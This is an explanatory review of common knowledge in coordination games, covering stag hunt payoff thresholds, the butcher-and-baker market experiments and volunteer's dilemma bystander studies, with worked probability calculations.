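# Public announcements, private messages and coordination: the experimental evidence

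## What common knowledge is and why a public announcement might matter

In the technical sense used by game theorists, philosophers and psychologists, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The idea matters most where people gain by acting together and lose by acting alone. They may all know the fact that makes joint action worthwhile and still hold back, because none of them can count on the others to act. A public announcement tells everyone the fact at once and lets everyone see that the others have been told. People who already knew the fact may still learn that the others know it, and that could be enough to get them to act. Experimenters have tested whether it is by giving some participants information in public and others the same information in private.

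### From private to common knowledge

*Common Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of students who arrive for a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that only she knows. Her knowledge is then private, meaning that she has no information about whether the others know. Then one student says openly, "Peter told me he will be late again." Everybody hears this and can see that everybody else hears it, so the instructor's lateness becomes common knowledge, although every student already knew about it.

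Shared knowledge lies in between. Suppose nobody speaks up, but a friend privately tells each student that all the others have also heard about the delay. Every student now knows the fact and knows that the others know it, but doesn't know whether the others were told the same thing. Knowledge is shared when everyone knows the fact, but the layers of knowing what others know stop at some finite number. This number is the order of knowledge. At the second order I know that you know, and at the third I know that you know that I know. Further private messages could add a fourth layer and a fifth.

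K¹ means that everyone knows the fact, and for m > 1, Kᵐ means that everyone knows that Kᵐ⁻¹ holds. Shared knowledge of order m means that everything from K¹ to Kᵐ holds, which does not guarantee that Kᵐ⁺¹ holds. Common knowledge means that Kᵐ holds for every m.

Nobody could think an endless list of such thoughts one by one. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed how a single remark could still put the whole series in place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his answer as a short list of conditions. The remark has to give everyone reason to believe that someone made it, and reason to believe that everyone else has the same reason. It has to indicate the fact, here that the instructor will be late. And people must be able to assume that others draw the same conclusions from it as they do. Each layer then follows from the one below, so a student could work out the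 fifth or the fiftieth if she needed it, though she normally doesn't. The conditions can easily fail, for example if one student has headphones on or another student thinks so. Philosophers still dispute whether real people ever fully meet them.

### Two uses of "private knowledge"

Before the remark, the students had both private knowledge and first-order shared knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives the example of two hikers who climb a mountain by different routes. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Each hiker has private knowledge of the storm, and because both know about it, the pair also has first-order shared knowledge.

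Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "private" knowledge, so readers need to check which meaning an experiment uses. In some designs, the participant knows a fact that the partner probably does not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one such condition, in which a messenger told the participant the day's price for a product but did not tell the partner. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, instead use "private" to mean that two people each know something but neither knows that the other knows it. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, created the same state in a laboratory game by showing every participant the same advice on screen without making it common knowledge that they all saw it. They call this mutual knowledge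 of level 1. The distinction matters because a participant may hold back under either meaning, but for different reasons. Under the first, her partner has probably heard nothing, which is a much simpler reason than under the second, where her partner is informed but may be unsure whether she is.

### The stag hunt

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching or fitting the others' choices. Experimenters on common knowledge most often use the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau. In Liddell and DeDeo's (2015) version, from *Common Knowledge on Networks*, each hunter has to choose between stag and rabbits before knowing what the others have chosen. Anyone can catch rabbits alone. A stag is worth more, but a hunter who pursues it alone suffers a serious setback.

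Suppose Anna and Ben play a game in which the safe choice pays *s*, successful joint action pays a larger amount, *h*, and a failed attempt pays nothing. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben joins | Ben plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna joins** | *h*, *h* | 0, *s* |
| **Anna plays safe** | *s*, 0 | *s*, *s* |

The game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In one, both join, and in the other, both play safe. These are equilibria because neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players prefer the one in which they join.

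If Anna thinks that Ben will join with probability *p*, joining brings her *p* × *h* on average, while the safe choice brings her *s* whatever he does. Joining is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *s*/*h*. In the experiments of *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, participants chose between a safe amount of at most 15 dollars or euros and an option that paid either 15 or nothing. With a safe amount of 9, the threshold is 9/15, or 0.6. If Anna gives Ben a 50 percent chance of joining, she can expect 7.50 from joining and should take the 9. At 70 percent, she can expect 10.50 and should join. If the safe amount is only 3, the threshold drops to 0.2, so she should join even if Ben is fairly unlikely to.

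The rule assumes that players care only about their average payoff. People who dislike risk will want more assurance than *s*/*h*, and so will people who would lose money if the attempt failed. A loss of *L* raises the threshold to (*s* + *L*)/(*h* + *L*), which is about 0.71 for a safe amount of 9 and a loss of 6.

Nobody in this game is tempted to exploit anybody. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, contrasts it with free-rider problems, where each person prefers to leave the work to others whatever they do, so that a group has to change people's motives, for instance by punishing shirkers. In a coordination problem the motives are already fine. What is missing is confidence. (A volunteer's dilemma, in which one person must pay a cost for all and each prefers that someone else does, is different again, and an announcement may work differently there.)

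### Why the layers could matter

Anna's choice depends on how likely Ben is to join. Ben faces the same payoffs, so his choice depends on how likely he thinks Anna is to join. To guess sensibly what Ben will do, Anna therefore has to guess what he expects of her. Now suppose that joint action pays 15 only on good days, which are one day in four, and nothing on bad days, while the safe choice still pays 9. A player who does not know what kind of day it is should always play safe, because joint action would pay only 3.75 on average even if the partner were certain to join. Suppose also that a player with no information about what the other knows assumes a fifty-fifty chance that the other knows what kind of day it is.

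Today is a good day and Anna knows it.

- She has no information about whether Ben knows. If he does not, he will play safe. His chance of joining is at most one half, below the 0.6 she needs, so she plays safe.
- She finds out that Ben knows too, but Ben has no information about her. He is now where she was a moment ago, and he plays safe. She can work this out, so she plays safe as well.
- She finds out that Ben also knows that she knows. Ben still has no information about whether she knows that he knows. If she does not, she is back in the first situation and will play safe, so he gives her at most one chance in two and plays safe. So, again, does she.

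Each new layer of knowledge about what the other person knows leaves doubt about the next layer, and that doubt makes joining risky at every layer before it. A public announcement removes the doubt at every layer, so joining becomes reasonable for both Anna and Ben. But both playing safe is still an equilibrium, so they also have to expect each other to read the announcement as a cue to join.

The regress arises only if both players are hesitant in this way. Chwe imagines two co-workers on a crowded bus who hear an acquaintance on the pavement invite them for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one sees the other look up at the shout but cannot tell whether the other has seen her, she stays on. Eye contact solves the problem because each sees that the other is looking back. In a second version, the person on the pavement is one passenger's boyfriend. That passenger will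 get off whatever the other does, so the other needs to know only that his partner heard the shout, and the higher layers of knowledge no longer matter.

The need for an announcement also depends on how much the players doubt that others know. If each informed player in the numerical example had thought it 80 percent likely that the other knew, Anna could have expected 12 from joining (provided informed players join), and no announcement would have been necessary. Theorists describe this with common *p*-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*" at every layer. Morris and Shin (1996) report in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that where common knowledge of a game makes coordination possible, common *p*-belief with *p* close enough to one makes approximate coordination possible.

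### Three predictions

How real people behave is a separate matter, and there are at least three plausible guesses.

One possibility is that only common knowledge is enough. This gives a clear forecast of behaviour: people would play safe at the second, third and tenth orders of knowledge, and switch in large numbers when they hear a public announcement. De Freitas and colleagues come close to this view when they write that in the stag hunt only common knowledge makes it rational to choose coordination. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Anna only needs confidence above *s*/*h* that Ben will coordinate, and she might get that from experience of him, or from a suspicion that he does not think very hard about these things.

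Another guess is that more layers help gradually. Each one removes a reason for doubt, so people feel somewhat safer and more of them join. Participation would then be highest after a public announcement.

The remaining possibility is that people stop after a few layers, so that a public announcement adds little to what a couple of well-chosen private messages can achieve. In this limited-depth, or level-k, reasoning, people take one, two or three steps of "what will the other do, given what they expect of me" and then decide. There is good reason to take this seriously. De Freitas and colleagues themselves note that people find it notoriously hard to process statements with more than two or three thoughts nested inside one another. Bolander and colleagues found that their 802 participants tried to coordinate at even the shallowest depths of shared knowledge, although the game had heavy penalties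 for getting it wrong.

A jump in coordination at common knowledge would not prove that people had reasoned through many layers of who knows what. Liddell and DeDeo simulated networks of people who join an activity only when it is common knowledge among enough of them that all are willing. They point out that a person can follow this rule with a single step of reasoning. She assumes that everyone else naively believes their own knowledge is shared by all, and she joins if enough people with that belief would join. People's choices can therefore show which states of knowledge they treat differently without showing how they tell those states apart.

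### Which comparison can tell them apart

The obvious experiment, comparing a public announcement with private knowledge, is a weak test because all three guesses predict more joining after the announcement. A participant whose partner has probably not heard the news needs only one step of reasoning to see that the partner will not take an opportunity they don't know about. The Association for Psychological Science explains the low rate of joining under private knowledge by saying that participants assumed the partner probably did not know the price. The low rate may therefore show only that people will not rely on an uninformed partner.

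Common knowledge is most usefully compared with shared knowledge, where the partner has the information and the participant knows it. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with a classroom game devised by the philosopher Dan Greco. Each student writes down the name of a US state. If all write the same one, and it is not the state they are in, each gets $10. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If the professor announces that she grew up in Maine, the students have an obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, a student who believes her has no reason to think that anyone else will write "Maine". In a third version, she whispers to each student that she is telling everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she is telling everyone. Every student then knows that the whole class has heard about Maine.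 A student who still hesitates does so because she thinks each of the others believes herself to be the only one who was told, so her doubt is about the higher layers of knowledge.

An experimenter who adds layers one at a time can see whether coordination stays flat and then jumps, rises gradually, or levels off early. But Lederman's discussion points to a weakness in this comparison, which is that statements about who has told whom that they told whom are confusing. In research he cites, people were essentially at chance in remembering reports with six nested attitudes. A student who ignores a four-layer whisper may have failed to follow it, or may suspect that the others have, and in either case the experimenter has not created the intended knowledge. A loudspeaker announcement is also easier to follow than a chain of messages, and it may seem more official or more like a recommendation.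 A gap between shared and common knowledge is much better evidence than a gap between private and common knowledge, but the design has to keep these other differences small.

### Where the idea came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act in concert only if they know what to expect of one another. The modern discussion starts with the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) considers a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each has to think of a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. In a simpler version, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people win a prize if both name "heads" or both name "tails". Schelling used the term "focal points" for the answers on which people's expectations converge.

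In *Convention* (1969), Lewis took up Schelling's games and treated the conventions of language as equilibria sustained by common knowledge. He introduced "common knowledge" as a technical term but later called it unfortunate, because what people hold in common in this way need not even be true. Morris Friedell had worked out a mathematical treatment two years before *Convention*. Economists adopted Robert Aumann's 1976 version, which describes each person's information by the situations she cannot tell apart. A fact is common knowledge between Anna and Ben if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the real one by a chain of steps, each leading to a situation that Anna or Ben cannot tell apart from the one before. Theorists could check this condition instead of an endless list of statements about what each person knows the other knows. They went on to use the coordinated attack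 problem and the electronic mail game to study how far many, but finitely many, levels of such knowledge fall short of common knowledge.

Chwe brought the idea to a wider public in 2001. He argued that public ceremonies work partly by letting members of an audience know what the other members know. In one of his examples, after a rise in the price of bread led to riots in Egypt in 1977, the government gradually made the loaves smaller, which each buyer could notice without knowing how many others had. Another example is the Macintosh, a computer worth more to each buyer if others bought it too. Apple launched it during the Super Bowl, when viewers knew that a vast number of others were watching. These cases are suggestive, but a price rise differs from a smaller loaf in more than its publicity, and nobody recorded what the buyers or viewers thought about one another. Psychologists came to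 the question late. When Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and their colleagues published their first experiments on it, the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) still described cooperation that benefits both sides as little studied.

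## The butcher and baker experiments

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker turned the stag hunt into a story about a baker and a butcher. The baker can make dinner rolls, which bring a small profit whatever the butcher does, or hot dog buns, which bring a larger profit but only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher faces a matching choice, and hot dogs are worth making only when their price that day is high enough. A baker who learns that the price is high still has to guess whether the butcher knows it too, and whether the butcher expects the baker to make buns.

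The team ran four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that the researchers paired them and paid them according to what both players chose.

### What the players knew

In every condition the price was high and the player knew it. The conditions differed in how the player learned this and in what the player could infer about the partner. The conditions were as follows for the baker.

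- Private knowledge: a messenger tells the baker the price. The baker has no information about what the butcher knows.
- Shared knowledge of the second order: the messenger tells the baker the price and has also told the butcher. The butcher does not know that the baker knows.
- Shared knowledge of the third order: the messenger has told the butcher the price and has also told him that the baker would hear it. The butcher therefore knows that the baker knows, but he does not know that the baker is aware of this.
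- Common knowledge: a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone in the market.

Accounts of the private condition differ on whether the butcher was told the news. In the Association for Psychological Science's account, the messenger did not tell him, but according to the paper's abstract, the news was "revealed to each partner separately". This may not matter much for the baker's decision, because in either case she has only her own guess about him to go on.

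### How many chose to work together

Two published summaries give the share of participants who took the risk. Thomas gave the first set of figures to the Harvard Gazette soon after the paper appeared. The second comes from a report on Pinker's 2016 lecture.

| | Harvard Gazette | Association for Psychological Science |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | about 15% | about 10% |
| Shared knowledge, both orders | about 50% | just under half |
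| Common knowledge | about 85% | about 90% |

Both sets of figures are round numbers for the work as a whole, and the differences between them are much smaller than the differences between the conditions. Thomas called the result "just a whopping effect", which seems fair. If the 1,033 people were split evenly across four experiments with four conditions each, each group would have about 65 people. With groups of that size, the gap between 50 and 85 percent is more than four standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation for it even within a single experiment.

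As explained earlier, the comparison between shared and common knowledge is the more useful one. About half of the participants still made dinner rolls even when they knew that the butcher had heard the price.

### Two layers or three

The Association for Psychological Science reports one figure, just under half, for both kinds of shared knowledge. Telling a participant that the butcher also knew that she knew seems to have added little or nothing.

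None of the three predictions in the previous section fits this pattern well. If people would join only under common knowledge, participation in the shared conditions should have been about the same as in the private one, but it was at least three times as high. If every layer made people a little more willing to join, the third-order message should have led to higher participation than the second-order one. And if two or three layers worked as well as an infinite number, the loudspeaker should not have raised participation by another 35 to 45 percentage points.

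Thomas's figures could reflect a mixture of people who need different amounts of information before they join. If more information never makes anyone less willing, about 15 percent of participants would try joint work whatever they knew about the partner, and another 35 percent would try it once they knew that the partner had heard the price. A further 35 percent would join only after a public announcement, and the last 15 percent would refuse even then. This is only an inference from group totals. The result is odd because someone who reasons two steps ahead should hesitate at the second order ("he doesn't know that I know, so he'll play safe") and join at the third, when that worry is gone. Hardly anyone seems to have done so. Perhaps few people reason exactly two steps, or perhaps the third-order message was too complicated for them to use.

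The evidence that the third layer had no effect is also weaker than the evidence that the loudspeaker had a large one. In groups of 65, a real difference of ten percentage points between the two shared conditions would be only slightly larger than one standard error, so a single experiment could easily miss it. Even with all four experiments pooled, a five-point difference would be hard to detect. The third layer could therefore have had a small benefit, but not one close to the loudspeaker's.

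### What the payoffs imply

If a failed attempt at joint work earns nothing, the stag hunt threshold of *s*/*h* applies here too, where *s* is the safe profit from working alone and *h* is the joint profit. A player needs to be about 91 percent sure that her partner will join in if joint work pays 10 percent more than working alone, 67 percent sure if it pays 50 percent more, and 50 percent sure if it pays double.

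The shares in the table can be used to estimate the butcher's chance of joining, because in each story he is also in one of the four states of knowledge. After a loudspeaker announcement he knows exactly what the baker knows, and people in that position joined about 85 percent of the time. In the third-order story he knows that the baker knows the price, but not that she knows he knows it too. This is second-order knowledge, and people who had it joined about half the time. In the second-order story he has only private knowledge, and people with only that joined about 15 percent of the time.

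| The baker's knowledge | The butcher's knowledge | Chance that he joins | Joint work is the better bet if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second order | Private | about 15% | nearly 7 times the safe profit |
| Third order | Second order | about 50% | more than twice the safe profit |
| Common | Common | about 85% | at least 18% more than the safe profit |

If the joint profit was between 1.18 and 2 times the safe profit, a player who correctly predicted her partner's behaviour would join after the announcement and play safe in both shared conditions. Most participants did join after the announcement. But about half also joined at the second order, where a butcher in the position described would have played safe about 85 percent of the time, so joining was a mistake unless the joint profit was very large.

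Half of the participants with second-order knowledge took a risk that they should have avoided according to the full chain of reasoning. They may have concluded that the butcher would want to make hot dogs because he knew the price, without considering the situation from his side. Or they may have considered it but forgotten that he lacked a piece of information they had. Either way, their choices make it harder to read the results as showing that people work through the layers, since second-order knowledge involves very few.

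The team also varied the amount of money at stake, which a player following the threshold rule should respond to. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that only about 15 percent of participants with private knowledge cooperated, "even if we varied the payouts, or the number of people involved". On its face, this suggests that participants paid attention to who knew what and rather little to the money.

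It would be wrong to conclude, though, that they ignored the payoffs altogether.

The private condition is a poor test of whether money affects the decision. A baker who thinks that the butcher has probably heard nothing will consider him very unlikely to join. Raising the joint profit from, for example, one and a half times the safe profit to double it lowers the threshold only from 67 to 50 percent, so she should refuse in both cases. The shared conditions would be a better test, because a player there might reasonably put the partner's chance of joining near the middle of the range, where a change in the threshold could change the decision.

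The number of people should matter in the same way. If a venture needs four partners and each joins independently with a probability of 85 percent, the chance that all four join is only about 52 percent. A careful player should therefore be more hesitant in larger groups after a public announcement. Group size should matter less when knowledge is private, because she already has little confidence that the others will join.

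### Other explanations for the loudspeaker effect

In these conditions, participants always got private or shared knowledge from the messenger and common knowledge from the loudspeaker. They may therefore have been responding to some other difference between a messenger and a loudspeaker.

The loudspeaker story is easier to follow, and participants who lose track of who told whom might fall back on dinner rolls because they are safe. Such confusion could well explain why the third-order message produced no more joint work than the second-order one, since someone who gave up on its last clause would be left with the simpler fact that the butcher knew the price. Confusion is less convincing as an explanation of the whole pattern, because the private story is at least as simple as the loudspeaker story and produced the least joint work. The second-order story isn't very hard either, and half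 of the participants who read it still refused.

Distrust of the messenger is harder to dismiss. When the baker hears the loudspeaker, she only has to assume that the butcher was within earshot, but with the messenger she has to trust his word that the butcher was told. Suppose that joint work pays one and a half times the safe profit, so that she needs to be 67 percent sure the butcher will join. If she thinks an informed butcher would join 85 percent of the time, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the messenger told him, her confidence is 51 percent and she plays safe, without considering what the butcher knows about her. Participants clearly trusted the messenger to some extent, because shared knowledge produced far more joint work than private knowledge did, but partial trust would be enough to create a gap between shared knowledge and the loudspeaker announcement.

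A loudspeaker may also sound like an instruction. A participant who hears it tell the whole market that hot dogs are selling well might take the announcement as a hint about what the market, or the experimenter, wants her to do. Paying people for results reduces the temptation to please the experimenter but doesn't remove the problem, because in a coordination game a hint is worth following whenever the partner is likely to follow it too. The helping game helps somewhat with this problem. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* predicted that people in that game would shirk when they thought others felt compelled to help, so knowing more about the others could make a person less willing to act.

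De Freitas and colleagues, who include Pinker, concede a broader version of this point. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea together by responding to the full moon, and no coral has to consider what the others know. Similarly, they write, a public event "could directly trigger an urge to coordinate" in people. They also describe a hunting version of the game, in which participants were more likely to go after large prey when a public smoke signal revealed it than when a sequence of one-way messages did. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to loudspeakers or hot dogs. But this version also compared a single public event with a chain of messages, so it does not resolve the questions of simplicity and trust.

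Two further conditions would help settle the matter. In the first, the messenger would tell the butcher and the baker the news while they stood together, which creates common knowledge without a loudspeaker. If about 85 percent still chose joint work, distrust of messengers and the official sound of an announcement could be dismissed as explanations. In the second, both would hear the loudspeaker, but each would have reason to think the other was out of town. If participation fell to the level of the private condition, the loudspeaker itself could not explain the higher participation.

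The online setting raises a different concern. Each participant read about the loudspeaker on her own screen and was paired with a stranger she could not see. To treat the price as common knowledge, she had to assume that her partner was reading the same story. *Best practices in replication* discusses a similar problem in a repeat of a laboratory coordination game. Participants in the repeat read the instructions on their individual screens, while in the original experiment someone had also read them aloud to the room. The paper treats this as an important departure, because hearing the instructions together let the original participants know that everyone had the same information. It uses the term "common information" instead of "common knowledge" for what a laboratory can create.

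In the market game, however, this weakness probably led the experiment to understate the loudspeaker's effect. A participant who doubted that her partner had read about the same loudspeaker would have been less willing to join, bringing the results of the loudspeaker condition closer to those of the others. A real announcement to people in the same room might lead more than 85 percent of participants to join.

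### Replications

No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the market game with the same stories, conditions and payments. The evidence for the result comes from the four original experiments and from related studies, many by members of the same group. The effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. An independent repeat would still be valuable, particularly for comparing the second and third orders, because the original groups were probably too small to detect a modest difference between them.

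The low figures for private and shared knowledge may not carry over to other games. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016) ran a laboratory experiment on coordination without common knowledge, and about 76 percent of participants chose the option that was best for everyone if all chose it. The researchers attribute coordination failure to first-order beliefs in 9 percent of players and to higher-order beliefs in another 9 percent. Their explanation concerns pure coordination games, in which players gain only by matching one another, so no choice pays the same whatever the partner does. In the market game, a baker who doubts the butcher has such a choice, dinner rolls, and that may be a large part of why so few participants took the risk without an announcement.

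## Who helps when the need is announced: bystander experiments

The butcher and the baker both gain if both act, but some jobs need only one person, and everybody would rather somebody else did them. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed such situations as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, a person who learns that others know about the need may have good reason to do nothing, so a public announcement could make each person less likely to help.

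### The merchants' game

In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, Thomas, Julian De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker turned the dilemma into another market story. Jarrett (2016) gives the payoffs in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*. Each participant imagines renting a market stall and earning $1 a day. On some days the manager needs one merchant to help get supplies, and whoever helps loses half that day's earnings. If nobody helps, the manager fines every merchant $1, which leaves them all with nothing.

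With two merchants, and assuming that both pay if both come forward, the payoffs are as follows. Anna's comes first in each cell.

| | Ben volunteers | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna volunteers** | $0.50, $0.50 | $0.50, $1 |
| **Anna shirks** | $1, $0.50 | $0, $0 |

The game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. Either Anna volunteers and Ben shirks, or Ben volunteers and Anna shirks. Each prefers the one in which the other volunteers. In the stag hunt, they agreed on the better equilibrium and lacked only confidence in each other, which a loudspeaker announcement could provide. Here, an announcement gives both the same information but doesn't indicate which of them should volunteer.

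There is also an equilibrium in which each merchant leaves the decision to chance. Anna earns $0.50 for certain if she volunteers. If she shirks, she earns $1 when somebody else volunteers and nothing when nobody does. Let *q* be the chance that none of the others volunteers. Shirking then earns her 1 − *q* dollars on average. She has to be indifferent between volunteering and shirking, because otherwise she would take the better option. If all the merchants reasoned the same way, they would all volunteer or all shirk, and each would wish to have done the opposite. She is indifferent when 1 − *q* = 0.5, so *q* must be one half.

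Suppose that each of *n* merchants volunteers with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that none of the other *n* − 1 volunteers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this equal to one half gives

*p* = 1 − (1/2)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that nobody at all volunteers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Merchants | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | about 16% | about 42% |
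| 10 | about 7% | about 46% |

For other payoffs, the one half in the formula becomes the cost of volunteering divided by the benefit of having the job done.

Each merchant volunteers less often in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the group as a whole also becomes less likely to produce a volunteer. This happens because Anna must face an even chance that nobody else will help, whatever the size of the group. Only her own chance of volunteering brings the risk that nobody helps below one half, and in a large group that chance is tiny.

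The merchants also gain nothing from being able to shirk. Each earns $0.50 on average, the same as if she volunteered every time. If they could agree to take turns, with one volunteering each time, each would average $0.75 in a pair and $0.90 in a group of five.

These figures depend on every volunteer paying. If the manager drew lots among the volunteers and charged only one of them, the equilibrium rates would rise to about 67 percent in pairs and 26 percent in groups of five, so individuals would still help less in the larger group.

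### Why the answer alternates

The calculation so far assumes that the need for help is common knowledge. When one merchant knows more than the other about who has heard of the need, neither has to choose at random whether to help.

- **Private knowledge.** The messenger tells only Anna. Ben has heard nothing and will not volunteer, so she earns $0.50 by volunteering and nothing by shirking. She volunteers.
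- **Second order.** The messenger has also told Ben, but Ben does not know that Anna has heard. Ben is now where Anna was a moment ago. He thinks the job falls to him and volunteers, so Anna can shirk and keep her dollar.
- **Third order.** Ben knows that Anna has heard, but he does not know that she knows about him. He expects her to think that she is alone and to volunteer, so he shirks. Anna can work this out, and she volunteers.
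- **Fourth order.** Ben knows that Anna knows he has heard, but he thinks she takes him to be unaware of her. He expects her to leave the job to him, so he volunteers, and Anna shirks.

Ben is always one layer behind Anna, and she does the opposite of what she expects someone in his position to do, so each new layer reverses the answer. In the stag hunt she does the same as she expects him to do, which is why one hesitant player at the bottom of the chain could make everybody above hesitate too. After a public announcement, neither merchant is a layer behind the other, so the chain has no bottom to start from and they have to guess again.

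In a Behavioral Scientist excerpt from his 2025 book, Pinker gives an everyday example of second-order knowledge. A landlord needs one of the tenants to change the oil filter on the furnace. You walk down the hallway and overhear him telling a neighbour about it. If you tiptoe away unnoticed, the neighbour will think the job is his.

Anna does not have to be certain of any of this, because with these payoffs she should volunteer whenever she thinks there is less than a 50 percent chance that somebody else will. The alternation can therefore survive many mistakes by other people, as long as most of them behave as expected.

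### What the participants did

The team recruited more than 2,000 people through the online platform Mechanical Turk for three experiments and placed them in groups of two or five. Participants knew the market was fictional but the money was real. They got the news from a loudspeaker or a messenger, as in the butcher and baker experiments.

According to Pinker's account in Behavioral Scientist, helping rose and fell as predicted: participants volunteered when they had private knowledge, shirked when they had second-order knowledge, volunteered again at the third order and shirked again at the fourth. After the loudspeaker announcement, the rate of volunteering was in between. Pinker writes that participants behaved "more or less" as people who reason about each other's reasoning should. He gives the direction of each change but not its size, which limits what the pattern can show about individuals.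 If a minority followed every message and the majority ignored the layers of knowledge, the same pattern would appear, with smaller changes.

Even so, the pattern is harder to explain away than the loudspeaker effect in the market game. Distrust of the messenger, or trouble with long messages, might make one choice steadily more common as the messages grew longer. It is hard to see how either could make that choice less common, then more common, then less common again.

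The last fall in volunteering, at the fourth order, is the least secure evidence of reasoning. Participants confused by the fourth-order message might have guessed, which would pull a high rate of volunteering down towards one half. But participants who merely ignored the final clause would have responded as if to the third-order message and volunteered, so that kind of confusion would have hidden the fall. A fourth-order rate well below one half would be much stronger evidence of reasoning than a rate close to one half.

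The step from the second order to the third made little or no difference in the butcher and baker experiments, possibly because people could not follow the longer message. In the merchants' game, enough people understood a similar message to change the result. Perhaps it is easier to use there because it amounts to a short and rather alarming thought, "they expect me to do it". A baker who learns that the butcher knows she has heard the price has less clear guidance, because she still has to decide whether he is confident enough to make hot dogs.

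### Two merchants or five

Participants who heard the loudspeaker were less likely to help in groups of five than in pairs, which is the classic bystander effect. Pinker reports that the number of merchants made no difference, or a very small one, when participants had private knowledge or intermediate orders of knowledge.

This makes sense for private knowledge, because four merchants who have heard nothing can help no more than one can. It also makes sense for second-order knowledge. If each of the others thinks he is the only one who knows, one of them is enough to do the job, so Anna can shirk whether there are four of them or one.

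At the third order, the theory is less clear about what a careful player should do. In a pair, Anna should volunteer unless Ben is more than 50 percent likely to do so by mistake. In a group of five, she faces four people who all expect her to act. If each of them has only a 16 percent chance of volunteering anyway, there is an even chance that at least one will. Some people at the second order probably did volunteer, out of kindness or confusion, so a careful player had a stronger reason to shirk in the larger group. If group size made almost no difference here, participants probably considered only what someone in the others' position would do, and didn't work out the chance that at least one of the four would volunteer anyway.

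### Diffusion of responsibility

The older explanation came from research that followed a murder. In March 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 37 people had seen the killing of Kitty Genovese in Queens and had not called the police. The newspaper later corrected the story. Only six people witnessed parts of the attacks, two did call the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until an ambulance came. By then the case had prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to study whether the presence of other people affects helping in emergencies, as Barleben and O'Mahony recount in *Bystander Effect*.

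In an experiment published in 1968, participants who witnessed a staged epileptic seizure were less likely to call for help if they believed others were witnessing it too. In other experiments, the same researchers staged a crash followed by moans, or let smoke pour from a ventilator. About 30 percent of participants who were alone failed to respond, compared with 80 percent of those sitting beside an accomplice who kept filling in a questionnaire.

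Darley and Latané explained the effect as diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, lists two other explanations from psychologists. People may fear looking foolish if they misread the situation, and they may take the calm of others as a sign that nothing is wrong. The accomplice with the questionnaire could have had all three effects at once. In the merchants' game, the instructions made clear that the manager needed help and what would happen if none came, and no participant saw another person sitting still.

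In the experiments, group size had a clear effect on helping only after the public announcement. The simplest version of the diffusion account, that people help less when more people are present, predicts an effect in every condition.

A defender could reply that responsibility spreads only among people who know about the need, which would explain why helping is high when Anna alone knows and lower when Ben knows too. But this does not explain why helping rises and falls between the second, third and fourth orders, since everyone in the group knows about the need at all three.

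Fear of blame is a better explanation. At the second order, nobody knows that Anna has heard, so nobody can blame her for doing nothing. At the third order, Ben does know, and she may help to avoid his blame. This explains why helping first falls and then rises. It does not explain why participants shirked at the fourth order, where Ben still knows that she has heard. It also does not easily explain why the loudspeaker, which exposes everybody to blame, produced less helping than private knowledge did.

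The volunteer's dilemma explains the results with one rule, while the diffusion account needs several. But much of the evidence against the blame version comes from the fourth-order condition, which had the hardest message to follow.

### Waiting for someone else

Campos-Mercade separated the two explanations differently, by looking at when people help. In a laboratory experiment, one participant, the victim, lost money over time, and any bystander could stop the loss by paying a fixed cost. People who feel less responsible in a group have a reason not to help at all, while those who are willing to help but hope someone else will pay have a reason to wait. Most bystanders alone with the victim helped immediately. With two bystanders, most of those who helped did so only after several seconds, and with four they waited even longer. The delay is good evidence that bystanders were waiting for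 one another, at least when everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing.

Victims got help sooner, and more often, when there were more bystanders, contrary to what the theory predicts. Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people, since about 30 percent of participants never helped. If the others would all help sooner or later, a victim with one bystander has a 30 percent chance of getting no help. That chance falls to 9 percent with two bystanders and to below 1 percent with four.

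Earlier experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, which Campos-Mercade reviews, support the same conclusion. Participants volunteered less often in larger groups but more often overall than the equilibrium predicts, and large groups were more likely than small ones to produce at least one volunteer. In very large groups, of up to 300 people, group size made no difference to participants' behavior. The equilibrium therefore seems to predict fairly well how individuals respond to a few more bystanders, but it predicts poorly whether anyone will help. Even if merchants in pairs volunteered at exactly the predicted rate of 50 percent, a group of five would be less likely than a pair to produce a volunteer only if each of the five volunteered less than about 24 percent of the time.

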